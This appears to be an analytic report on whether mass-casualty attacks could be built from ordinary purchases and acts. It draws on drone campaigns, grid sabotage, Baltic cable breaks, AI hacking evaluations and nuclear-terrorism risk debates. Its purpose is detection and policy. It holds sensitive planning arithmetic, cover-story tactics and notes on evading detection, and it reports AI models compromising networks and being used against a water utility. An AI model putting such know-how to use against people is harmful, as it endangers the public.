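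The explosive charge is much more revealing. Quarries and demolition firms use explosives, but they normally need a licence and have no reason to attach a charge to a camera drone. Outside an army, almost anyone would recognise arming a drone as a sign of a dangerous project. The ingredients of an explosive are less conclusive because some are common farm or industrial goods, but a buyer may still stand out by ordering far too much or having no business that needs them.

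Islamic State, the Houthis in Yemen and Ukraine's security service have used drones with ordinary commercial parts, though none of them is a typical buyer of such parts.

### Islamic State's quadcopters

Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2017, bought small four-rotor drones and adapted them to drop munitions. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, traced the group's purchases of drones and related parts to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. One buyer, Siful Haque Sujan, ran technology companies in Britain and used invented names. On 24 March 2015 he placed the same order twelve times with a North American company, each time for about $1,400 of drone parts to be delivered to a Turkish city near the Syrian border. A single order would have looked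 like a hobbyist's, but the company received all twelve and could have compared them.

The complete drones were harder to notice. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces captured weapons, recorded 28 of Islamic State's quadcopters. Its *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) follows seven back to distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan. One came from a batch of 150 sent to a company in Dubai, which said its small electronics shop had sold them singly to customers paying cash. The shopkeeper had no obvious way of telling which customer was dangerous.

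Purchases of explosive ingredients were easier to trace. A mobile phone shop in the same Turkish city ordered six tonnes of a metallic paste, used mostly in paint, in a single purchase. The distributor identified the sale as unusual when investigators later reviewed its customer list with it. Conflict Armament Research found no proof that the shop knew where the paste was going, and the owner's brother denied ever selling to Islamic State. In April 2015, journalists photographed porters carrying several hundred sacks of fertiliser across the border into the group's territory. Islamic State complained in a report that Turkey then closed the border gate to a shipment of 125 tonnes. The group also made large bombs and rockets, so someone who wanted only drone charges would need much less material and would be harder to spot.

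Sujan's network also hired unwitting specialists online. In 2015 one of its front companies commissioned software and cameras for a system to track flying objects, which Islamic State may have wanted to use to shoot down aircraft. The company said the system was for weather balloons, and later for monitoring crop-spraying. It avoided video calls, and a car-hire firm in Istanbul paid one of the bills. The cover story was good enough to get the work started, but the contractors had months to notice that the customer was odd, and some became suspicious and ended their contracts early. There is no evidence that anyone finished the system.

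At the campaign's peak in spring 2017, Islamic State carried out from 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month. An American general said 70 drones in 24 hours had once nearly halted the Iraqi advance. But military officials believed the bombings had killed only a little over a dozen people in total. The number of injured is less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, while a surgeon in Mosul estimated that one hospital received at least ten drone casualties a day, which would be about 300 a month.

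By September 2017 Islamic State had lost Mosul, and reported sightings of its drones had fallen to seven that month. Shops still sold drones, but the group had lost much of the territory where it armed, stored and launched them, and its opponents' defences had also improved.

### Houthi kits

The Houthis, who seized Yemen's capital in 2014, began with drones made in Iran. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* describes seven captured drones that were identical, some with consecutive serial numbers. An eighth had a crude frame, probably made in Yemen, but mostly the same components as the other seven. The frame is a drone's largest part and presumably the hardest to smuggle, so it made sense to build it locally.

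A larger Houthi drone had an engine from a German company that makes motors for model aircraft. Somebody had ground off the serial number, but United Nations investigators recovered it. They traced the engine to a batch of 21 that the manufacturer had sent to a company in Greece in 2015 and that then went to Iran. An engine like this is an ordinary hobby product, but an innocent owner would have little reason to remove its serial number.

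Newer seizures include many more foreign parts. *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) reports that Conflict Armament Research examined more than 800 missile and drone components from shipments intercepted in the Red Sea. Only 5% came from Iran, and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories. Iran's contribution to the weapons was larger than its share of the parts. The parts arrived as kits, with codes showing which weapon each piece belonged to, and the missiles had Iranian names. Someone who understood the whole design had chosen the parts, collected them and labelled them for assembly.

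The Houthis may now need less of this help. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, finds that they make many of their systems inside Yemen from smuggled and imported components, and that this dispersed supply survived heavy American and Israeli bombing. But the Houthis govern north-western Yemen and control the local police, so they can run workshops and test weapons without having to hide from the authorities there.

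### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from lorries parked nearby. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 117 drones were launched, each costing $600 to $1,000, for a total of roughly $70,000 to $117,000. The drones were cheap, but the attack took long preparation. Stars and Stripes (2025) quotes the SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, as saying that work began in November 2023, about 19 months earlier.

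The drones travelled inside wooden cabins that looked like ordinary freight. Forces News, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the organisers recruited lorry drivers who did not know what they were carrying. The SBU secretly checked that none of the drivers had links to Russia's security services, a check few private employers could make.

According to United24 Media's *Drunk Drivers, Near Exposure, and a Massive Strike*, one driver nearly found out when an associate accidentally opened the roof of a cabin and exposed the equipment inside. The team told him the drones were for monitoring wildlife and catching poachers, and gave him a bonus. Maliuk said the driver believed it. The story was plausible because people do use drones for this, but a visible explosive charge would have been much harder to explain.

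Maliuk told RBC-Ukraine that some other drivers went on a drinking binge at Easter and could not be reached, and that this and the May holidays delayed the operation by about a month. A driver who thinks he is delivering a cabin has no reason to think the date is important, and the SBU could hardly tell him why it was.

Most of these details come from the SBU, which likes to publicize the operation and has good reason to call the drivers innocent. If some of them had guessed the truth, saying so could expose them to prosecution in Russia. Still, most probably knew nothing, because telling them would have added a serious risk for little benefit.

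The amount of damage is disputed. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about ten destroyed, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A German general said more than a dozen were damaged, about 10% of Russia's strategic bombers, according to StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia's Strategic Bombers*. Satellite pictures analysed by the Washington Post showed at least 12 damaged aircraft, but clouds hid some of the bases at first and Russia may have cleared away wreckage. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Russia admitted damage to several aircraft but disputed the extent.

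The American and German figures deserve more weight than Ukraine's or Russia's, since both governments supported Ukraine and had little reason to understate its success. The American figure implies that the SBU launched about six drones for each aircraft hit, which was still a remarkable result for cheap equipment. But Janes, a defence publisher, reports that an attack on a fifth base failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

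### What the shops did not supply

| User | What an ordinary buyer could obtain | What came from a state or an armed group with territory |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Quadcopters, cameras and spare parts | Captured factories and explosives, and land on which to store and launch drones |
| The Houthis | Many electronic parts and some small engines | Iranian airframes and kits, and workshops under Houthi rule |
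| The SBU | Cheap drones, lorries, cabins and drivers | Smuggled explosives, secret checks on drivers, trained pilots and a way out for its agents |

The last column includes explosives for both Islamic State and the SBU. Islamic State did not need to hide them from the authorities in its own territory. The SBU did, but it had a government's smugglers and explosives experts. A private orchestrator in a peaceful country would have neither advantage. It might obtain enough for a few small charges, as terrorists sometimes do, but a contractor who knew he was preparing and fitting explosives would no longer believe that the drones were for counting deer.

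### How many drones would mass harm take?

If Islamic State made 60 drone attacks a month for four months, a dozen deaths would be roughly one for every 20 of its 240 attacks. This rate may be too low, because officials probably missed some deaths and because soldiers at war are more alert than civilians. At the other extreme, a Houthi drone reportedly killed six people when it exploded above a military parade in January 2019, but it was a purpose-built military drone, much larger than a quadcopter, and it reached a crowd.

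| Deaths per attack | Basis | Attacks needed for 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Rough average for Islamic State's bombings | 20,000 |
| 1 | Round number for comparison | 1,000 |
| 6 | The Houthi attack on the parade | about 170 |

A thousand deaths is only the low end of mass harm. The last row is also optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes that every drone does as well as one that made the news, and such tables rarely include drones that failed to arrive.

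Islamic State could reuse a quadcopter after it dropped its bomb, so 20,000 attacks would require fewer than 20,000 drones. But at 100 attacks a month, they would take more than 16 years, and outside a war zone the police would respond after the first attack. An orchestrator who wanted mass casualties before anyone could react would have to launch hundreds or thousands of drones at nearly the same time.

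At one death per drone, killing 1,000 people would take 1,000 drones, which would cost at most about $1 million at the prices CSIS gives. If 500 buyers each ordered two, no shop would notice anything unusual. But 1,000 drones is more than eight times as many as the SBU launched. Forces News describes five lorries at the Russian bases, or roughly 23 drones per lorry. At that rate, the larger attack would need more than 40 lorries, with drivers and places to park.

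The attacker would also need 1,000 explosive charges, which is a large quantity even if each charge is small. Somebody would have to make or steal them, store them, and fit them to the drones. Splitting the purchases keeps the shops from noticing how many drones are being bought, but a landlord, a neighbour or a fire inspector might see the whole collection in the warehouse. Handling more charges also makes an accident more likely, and an explosion in a rented warehouse would be hard to explain with a cover story about wildlife monitoring.

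A few armed drones are much easier to hide than a thousand, and they could kill several people or cause panic. The calculation also counts only direct deaths from explosives. Spiderweb did damage out of proportion to its size because each aircraft it hit was extremely valuable, and an attacker who could disable something thousands of people depend on would not need one drone per victim.

### Would autonomous swarms change this?

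An autonomous swarm is a group of drones that fly and coordinate with little or no human control. Some analysts expect these swarms to let small groups carry out large attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that advances from the war in Ukraine are making it easier for violent extremists to attack at greater scale, speed and range.

If every drone needs its own pilot, launching 1,000 drones together takes 1,000 trained people who know they are taking part in an attack. If one person can supervise 100 drones, it takes ten. Autonomy would therefore remove many of the participants most likely to confess, defect or talk to a friend.

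Spiderweb is only partial evidence for this view. CSIS reports that people flew the drones remotely while software kept them stable, and that software may also have helped with aiming. There is no public confirmation that any drone chose and struck a target by itself. CSIS expects later drones to combine these functions and carry out whole missions alone, which is plausible but still a forecast. The Houthi seizures reported in 2026 also involved a state sending kits to an armed group that knew how to assemble them.

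Better software doesn't itself reduce the number of charges or the space needed to store them, though it could reduce the number of drones needed if it made each one more accurate. At two deaths per drone instead of one, killing 1,000 people would take 500 drones, still more than four times as many as Spiderweb used. Autonomy would have to increase the deaths per drone far more than this before a vanload could kill 1,000 people. It does more to reduce the number of people who know about the plot, which makes the explosives relatively more important as a way to discover it.

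### Rules on parts and sales

Restricting the drones themselves is difficult because nearly all buyers are innocent. In 2017 the United Arab Emirates began requiring people to register drones individually. Such a register might have told investigators who bought the drone from Dubai, but it would probably not have stopped the sale. It is more useful for tracing a network after its first attack than for preventing that attack.

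International controls have also met resistance. According to the United Nations' account of a 2025 Security Council debate on Yemen, France's delegate regretted that the resolution was not more ambitious. Earlier proposals had included tighter control of dual-use components, which the delegate said would need further consideration.

Some checks barely inconvenience honest customers. In 2015 a company cancelled Sujan's order for ten surveillance detectors because the delivery address did not match his payment account. The same check catches ordinary fraud, so the company did not have to suspect terrorism. Conflict Armament Research recommends looking for similar mismatches between the buyer, the payer, the recipient and the goods. It found that local distributors could often see these when manufacturers could not, so a warning circulated only among manufacturers might have missed the Turkish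 phone shop.

Governments can restrict explosive ingredients more tightly than drones because the ingredients have fewer legitimate buyers, but the restrictions still affect those buyers. In October 2015 Turkey made sellers of high-nitrate fertiliser identify their customers more carefully and report sales to the authorities. After a series of car bombings, it suspended domestic sales in June 2016. The suspension made bombs harder to build, but it also deprived law-abiding farmers of a useful product.

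## Can attacks on power, cables and other infrastructure be built from ordinary acts?

An attack on a power line does harm by interrupting a service that thousands of people already depend on, so the attacker needs no factory, rare material or large stock of anything. Two of the four points of comparison, ordinary parts and small total size, help the attacker, and most of the preparation looks like travel.

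These attacks usually become recognizable only when they happen. Scouting can reveal one earlier, but not reliably, because engineers, surveyors, walkers and thieves also turn up near electrical equipment. A damaged fence is probably a sign of theft. Utility Dive reports that in the year after gunmen attacked the Metcalf substation in California, someone broke into the same site and stole saws and drills.

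An orchestrator cannot easily give the final step to an unwitting contractor, because shooting at a transformer, setting fire to cables or arming a drone to attack them is obviously a crime. Hired attackers may not know whom they are working for, which protects the orchestrator, but they can tell that the job is criminal. In 2024 Dylan Earl, a British man acting for Russia's Wagner Group, recruited others to burn a London warehouse holding goods for Ukraine. The men who lit the fire knew it was arson, whether or not they knew who was paying for it.

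### Substations in the United States

The Metcalf attack on 16 April 2013 disabled 17 large transformers. Nobody was hurt and no customer lost power (California Public Utilities Commission, *Incident Investigation Report*, 2013). Operators rerouted electricity during the 27 days it took to repair the site (VOA, 2014). Surveillance cameras recorded muzzle flashes but no faces (Los Angeles Times, *Sophisticated but low-tech power grid attack baffles authorities*, 2014).

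The damage was plainly deliberate, but investigators could not establish a motive. Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired the federal energy regulator at the time, called the attack domestic terrorism, while the FBI did not think it was. A $250,000 reward led to no arrests.

In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, and the utility needed four days to reconnect them all. An 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine died during the outage, and the state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. The sheriff found no evidence connecting the attack to a drag show scheduled in the county on the evening of the attack, though many people assumed the attackers wanted to stop it. Two years later, police had arrested no one and had not established a motive.

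Repair time is a poor guide to how long people go without power. When a gunman disabled a Utah substation in 2016, 13,000 customers lost power for a day, but the utility expected repairing or replacing the transformer to take at least six months (Behr, 2016, *Substation attack is new evidence of grid vulnerability*).

### The Baltic cables

Nobody doubted that the damage at Metcalf and in Moore County was deliberate, but in the Baltic Sea investigators often could not establish intent.

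In October 2023 a ship's anchor broke a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, which took about six months to repair. Two data cables broke in November 2024, and engineers fixed both within a fortnight. On Christmas Day that year the Estlink 2 power cable and several data cables failed, and Estlink 2 returned to service the following June. A data cable between Latvia and Sweden broke in January 2025. These breaks were expensive, but operators switched to other routes and supplies, and hardly any customers noticed.

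Investigators linked each incident to a particular ship but struggled to show what its crew had intended. China said the 2023 damage was an accident in a storm. Sweden's accident investigators could not determine whether a Chinese ship had dropped its anchor deliberately in November 2024. Finnish prosecutors charged three officers of the tanker *Eagle S* over Estlink 2, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. A Swedish prosecutor concluded that the break in January 2025 was not sabotage and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

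Cables around the world suffer some 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from fishing gear and anchors, so the base rate favours accidents. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American and European intelligence officials were leaning towards this explanation. Several politicians in the region found it hard to believe after so many breaks in so short a time. But badly maintained ships with inexperienced crews would also be expected to cause a run of accidents when they start using a shallow sea more often.

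If any of the breaks was sabotage, it is the best example in this field of a harmful act that looks ordinary. Even a witness on deck might have seen only bad seamanship. An anchor leaves the same mark on the seabed whether it was dragged deliberately or by accident, so proof of intent would have to come from the crew or their messages.

### Sabotage in Germany

On 3 January 2026, an arson attack on power cables cut electricity to about 45,000 households in south-west Berlin, or roughly 100,000 people. It also affected more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). DW (2026) reported that all the households had power again by the afternoon of 7 January, after the longest outage in the city's postwar history.

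A far-left organisation calling itself the Volcano Group claimed the attack online and said it was aimed at the fossil fuel economy. DW reported that federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. The wiki article *2026 arson attack on the Berlin power grid* reports that a group using the same name distanced itself from the attack a few days later. A claim of responsibility can explain an act that would otherwise have no clear motive, but anyone can publish one under a group's name.

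The investigation was slow. Koch-Klaucke's *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin* (2026) reported in mid-July that federal police had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough. Four days later, Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026) reported that investigators had apparently identified suspects. An earlier fire, in September 2025, had cut off power to about 50,000 Berlin households. Police searched suspects' homes six months later, according to n-tv's *Berliner Stromausfall-Verdächtige wehren sich gegen Razzia* (2026), and were still investigating four people a year after the fire, according to *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026).

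The investigation moved much faster when several attacks came close together. Around the start of September 2026, saboteurs struck the grid in two German states within hours of each other. Security officials in both states said they could not rule out a foreign power. That was reasonable, since the government had just blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on an airport. By that Friday, the interior minister had attributed the sabotage to a single climate activist. Police arrested a 48-year-old man the following Tuesday. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that he had explosives with him and that investigators had found several letters justifying the attacks.

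Officials could not tell from the acts alone whether they were dealing with a government or one man in a tent. Investigators looking for an orchestrator, human or AI, can likewise learn little from the damage about the size of the organisation behind it.

### Could an outage kill thousands of people?

The Berlin fire arguably caused mass harm, since 100,000 people lost power and many lost their heating in winter, but that is different from killing thousands of people.

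The argument that an attack on infrastructure could kill people on a large scale depends on power outages being both long and widespread. Without electricity, water pumps stop, food spoils, and hospitals depend on generators that need fuel. The people who would normally help have the same problems. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, told Congress that a suggested figure of nine in ten Americans dying within a year of losing the whole grid was in the correct range. He acknowledged that nobody had experienced such a loss.

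Large outages with other causes give some idea of the real numbers.

| Outage | Who lost power | Longest outages | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore County, 2022 | About 45,000 customers | Four days | One that officials attributed to it |
| Texas winter storm, 2021 | About 4.5 million homes | Several days | 246 officially; another estimate is about 700 |
| Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017 | Nearly all of 3.3 million people | About 11 months | About 3,000 more than expected |

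The official Texas figure is about one death for every 18,000 homes without power. At that rate, an outage the size of Berlin's would kill two or three people, and killing 1,000 would require cutting power to more than 18 million homes. With the higher estimate of deaths, it would require about six and a half million. Both estimates include some deaths that the cold would have caused anyway.

Puerto Rico is the best evidence that a long outage can kill thousands. Relative to the number of people affected, the disaster there was far deadlier than the Texas storm. But the hurricane also wrecked roads, houses and clinics, and nobody can say exactly how many of the victims would have lived if the power had stayed on. An attack on the grid alone would leave the roads open for repair crews.

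Those crews usually restore service long before they finish replacing equipment. American utilities have also shared spare transformers since 2006, partly to prepare for terrorism. Ukraine's grid has faced a harder test. During the winter of 2022–23, Russia fired more than a thousand missiles and drones at the country's energy system. Millions of people endured long blackouts, but the grid as a whole kept working. Ukraine had air defences and received a lot of donated equipment, but Russia also had far more firepower than any private group.

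Martin Braun, a power systems engineer at Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, reached a similar view after the September attacks. He told The Insider (*Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany*, 2026) that sabotage could black out individual regions for a long time, but that a lasting national blackout would be much harder to cause.

Spares and crews might still run short if many regions needed them at once. The repair records come mostly from single attacks, so they are less reassuring about simultaneous ones. An expert commission on the Berlin fire found that the city had solved the problem within days but was unprepared for anything larger or longer, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua.

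### Why many faults at once stand out

To cause an outage lasting months, an attacker would have to do more damage than repair crews could keep up with. In practice this means many attacks at nearly the same time, which are hard to mistake for accidents.

Suppose a country has 100 unexplained faults or break-ins at electrical sites each year, scattered at random. Two or more will fall on the same day about 11 times a year, so a pair is no cause for alarm. Five or more will do so only about once in 270 years. If five did happen on one day, each might look like vandalism to the local police, but anyone who saw all five reports should suspect a plan.

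A storm can also damage fifty sites in an afternoon, so the calculation works only for faults that don't share an innocent cause. This was the difficulty in the Baltic, where bad weather and ships in poor condition could cause a cluster of faults without any plot. But the weather is usually easy to check.

Simultaneity is also a sign that appears only after the attacks have begun. It helps police find the attackers and operators protect other sites, but it doesn't prevent the first outage. An attacker could avoid it by spreading the attacks over several months, but crews would then have time to repair each site before the next attack, and police would have longer to make an arrest.

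### Attacks through computers

A cyberattack removes most of the physical steps. Nobody has to travel to the site or carry tools, and an AI that did the work itself would not need contractors, who might later talk. One attacker can also reach many sites at once, which weakens the argument that a wide outage needs many people. The evidence would mostly be in network records and the accounts of companies that rent out computing power.

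AI models have become very good at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive said he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold for much longer.

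The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users, and had automatic protection but no defenders who could respond to an intrusion.

It also simulated a research company rather than a power station. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of computers, but being able to read a utility's files doesn't by itself let an intruder cause an outage. To do that, the attacker must reach the systems that run the machinery, understand what they do, and get past engineers and safety devices that may stop a dangerous command.

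Other tests come closer to this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's "Cooling Tower" test as a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026. A later version succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which cautions that the results do not show how models would do against defended systems in the real world. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October the consulting firm Booz Allen found that AI agents met every objective in eight industrial scenarios and moved physical equipment. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and ran the test in its own isolated laboratory, but the result still makes it hard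 to argue that unfamiliar industrial equipment will stop an AI.

IANS Research's *Hackers Used Anthropic’s Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a criminal attack in which Claude looked for routes into a water utility's industrial systems without any background information about them.

Past cyberattacks on machinery have caused less harm than many people feared. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours, largely by operating switches by hand. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but The New York Times reported that Israel had first tested it on similar machines. An AI might learn enough from manuals and simulations to make such tests unnecessary, though nobody has shown this for a whole power grid.

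Manual operation may also be less dependable now than it was in Ukraine. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a 2026 industry survey in which only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. Most of the others would need their computers back within two days, even if the attack damaged no equipment.

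## Does every extra step make a plot more likely to fail?

A gunman who attacks a substation needs a rifle and a way to get there. Terrorists who wanted an atomic bomb would need much more, and every requirement would give them another chance to fail. In *Atomic Obsession*, the American political scientist John Mueller (2010) lists 20 barriers in what he considers the most likely scenario, such as finding poorly guarded uranium, recruiting a skilled team that keeps quiet for months, and getting a working bomb to its target. He supposes that the group has an even chance of passing each barrier, which he considers absurdly generous. The chance of passing all 20 is then one half to the 20th power, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, the chance of passing them all is about 1 in 3.5 billion.

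### Levi's defence and Allison's reply

Michael Levi, an American security analyst, made a milder version of the argument in a 2007 book. He doubts that anyone can put meaningful numbers on a subject so poorly understood, but Mueller quotes one of his calculations. Even with only ten barriers and an 80% chance of overcoming each, a group would succeed about one time in ten, and might decide not to try.

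*Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of Levi's book, explains that terrorists must complete every step, so defenders need to stop them only once. Levi's "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism" is that what can go wrong for the terrorists might well go wrong. A government can therefore get good protection from several mediocre defences. If five independent checks each caught 30% of plots, together they would catch about 83%.

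Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, estimated in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years was more likely than not if governments did nothing new. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), he argues that Mueller's calculation reflects a misunderstanding of risk assessment. Some of the barriers come before a group tries to get uranium, so a group that has reached that point has already passed them. Others are unnecessary steps, such as having a skilled team waiting in the target country. Mueller also assumes that somebody will notice the theft, but in 18 known cases of trafficking in bomb material, nobody had reported the material missing.

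The point about early barriers is fair if police already know that a group is trying to buy uranium, but it does not improve the odds for a group that is only starting. The point about unnecessary steps is stronger, because a barrier that the group can avoid should not be included in the calculation.

Allison and Levi also use drug smuggling to support opposite conclusions. Allison calculates that authorities seize only about 13% of the cocaine that passes through Mexico on its way to the United States, and sees no reason why a bomb would be harder to bring in. Levi cites an estimate that 35% to 70% of the cocaine leaving South America for the United States arrives. A trafficker can profit despite those losses, but a group with one bomb could lose everything in a single seizure.

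Allison argues more broadly that because risk equals likelihood times consequences, it hardly matters whether the chance is 1% or 20%. Lewis, in *More Nuclear Terrorism*, was amused that Levi and Allison debated the likelihood of an attack online while agreeing that the exact answer was unimportant. But the difference between 1% and one in a million matters. If a bomb killed 500,000 people, as Allison thinks it could in a crowded city centre, a 1% chance would mean 5,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance would mean half a death. A sensible government would spend far more to prevent the first than the second.

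### Testing the multiplication

Multiplying the chances is correct if each figure is the chance that a group passes a barrier after passing all the earlier ones. Mueller uses the same figure for every barrier. He tried to make the barriers independent but admits that he did not entirely succeed.

Suppose half of all plotters are competent and pass each step with probability 0.9, while the other half are incompetent and pass each step with probability 0.1. The average chance of passing a step is then 0.5, so Mueller's method would again give about one chance in a million of completing 20 steps. But the competent plotters complete all 20 about 12% of the time and the incompetent ones almost never do, so about 6% of all plotters succeed. That is roughly 64,000 times the share that Mueller's method gives.

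This is because the first few steps remove nearly all the incompetent plotters. Half of the starters pass the first step, but 82% of those who remain pass the second, 89% pass the third, and about 90% pass each later step. If only one plotter in a hundred were competent, about 1 in 800 of all starters would still finish. Real groups also have advantages that help at many steps, such as plenty of money or government protection.

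Steps can also depend on each other in ways that hurt the plotters. Mueller points out that a group that chooses members for loyalty is less likely to have the skills it needs, and Aum Shinrikyo had roughly this problem with its sarin factory. If we know only that each of 20 steps would stop half of all plotters, the proportion who complete all 20 could be anything from zero to one half.

The number of barriers is also partly a matter of taste. Mueller combined some tasks to keep his list short.

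| Barriers | Chance at each | Chance of passing all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 80% | about 11% |
| 20 | 80% | about 1.2% |
| 20 | 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 40 | 50% | about 1 in a trillion |

If Mueller had split each barrier in two and given each half even odds, the plot would have looked a million times less likely to succeed, though the terrorists would have had to do the same things.

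Adding a required step to a plan cannot improve its chances if everything else stays the same, but some steps make the others more likely to work. For example, someone planning a surprise party can call the hall the day before to reduce the risk that guests will find the door locked.

None of this shows that nuclear terrorism is likely. The 6% comes from invented plotters, and nobody has shown that a real group could pass each of Mueller's barriers nine times out of ten. He could make a stronger case from one very hard barrier than from 20 moderate ones. If a group has one chance in 1,000 of getting enough uranium, its overall chance of success can't be higher, however competent it is at everything else. The 9/11 Commission reported that al-Qaeda apparently bought a cylinder of supposed uranium in Sudan around 1993 and then found that it was bogus. The story came from Jamal al-Fadl, the defector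 who later testified about chemical weapons in Khartoum. Mueller is suspicious of it because al-Fadl had stolen money from the group.

### Second attempts and easier routes

Mueller's basic calculation assumes the plotters get one try at each barrier. Some failures do end a plot, such as when a member talks to the police. Others only delay the plotters or cost them money, and they can try again, as A. Q. Khan did when a supplier refused him and he asked someone else. If plotters had three independent tries at each barrier, with a 50% chance of success each time, they would pass each one 87.5% of the time and all 20 about 7% of the time.

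Several groups might also try. Mueller calculates that 100 separate attempts, each with even odds at every step, would still leave less than one chance in 10,000 that any succeeded. He thinks a dozen serious attempts are more realistic. But if a dozen groups were drawn at random from the mixture of competent and incompetent plotters, the chance that at least one succeeded would be slightly more than half. Trying a dozen times would not help an incompetent group. Mueller adds that defenders would learn from each failure which weaknesses to fix, though the surviving plotters might learn something too.

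Plotters can also look for an easier route. Mueller thinks that stealing a bomb and receiving one from a government are both less likely to work than building one. He accepts that a variation in the delivery would partly remove the last four barriers. Removing them completely would make the even-odds figure 16 times as large, though still small, at about 1 in 65,000. A group can also choose a non-nuclear attack with fewer steps. According to Potter, several analysts have found that terrorist organisations are cautious about operations that might fail, even when their members are willing to die. Mueller notes that the September 11 hijackers needed little technical skill and did not have to trust any criminals or strangers.

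Small chances also accumulate over the years. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, calculates that a 10% chance of an attack each year would make one almost certain within 50 years, while a 1% chance would leave about a 60% probability of no attack in that time. He lost a bet with colleagues that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb by the end of 2014. He then put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher, and none occurred. If he was right, two decades without an attack would still happen about one time in four, so they are only modest evidence against him.

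The years without a nuclear explosion in a city are much stronger evidence against a higher estimate that Allison quoted in 2009. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of such an explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If that figure had stayed correct, the chance of no explosion in the 19 years since then would be about 1 in 70. At 1% a year it would be about 83%, so the record gives us little reason to prefer Mueller's estimate of one in a million to 1%.

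### How police found real plots

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Attackers carried out 18 of them, and the authorities stopped the other 68. In more than 80% of the foiled plots, the first clue came from police, federal agents or the public. Intelligence agencies supplied it in 13 cases.

In 29 of the foiled plots, the first clue was a report of a specific plan. Members of the public made 12 of these reports, and in another 12 cases the plotters approached an undercover agent or an informant for help. Reports of stockpiled weapons or materials were never the first clue, although police often found stockpiles when searching for another reason. Strom and colleagues could not explain this. The finding suggests that an orchestrator who spreads purchases among many shops is hiding something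 that shops and neighbours seldom reported anyway.

*The Plots that Failed* (Erik Dahl, 2011) examines 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans from 1987 to 2010. Of the 89 domestic plots that the authorities stopped, 66 involved tips from the public, informants or undercover agents, and 11 involved intercepted communications. Dahl concludes that plots usually fail because police or agents get precise information about what a particular group is doing, often from someone local, and seldom because an analyst connects subtle clues. His earlier brief for the Belfer Center, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, gives the example of a 1993 plan to bomb New York landmarks. The same agencies had failed to prevent the World Trade Center bombing a few months earlier, but this time the FBI had an informant among the plotters.

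Strom and colleagues found only three cases in which a link to another investigation or an intelligence database triggered the full inquiry. But they also found that clues might have prevented seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead. Before September 11, the CIA knew that two of the hijackers had travelled to the United States but did not tell the FBI in time. The information it failed to share was about two particular men and was not subtle.

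Local sources can also harm an investigation. In 2009 Najibullah Zazi was planning to bomb the New York subway. The authorities were watching him, partly because British intelligence had intercepted emails to his contact in Pakistan. New York police officers asked a local imam about the case, and the imam warned Zazi. Federal agents, who were listening to Zazi's calls, had to arrest him sooner than they wanted.

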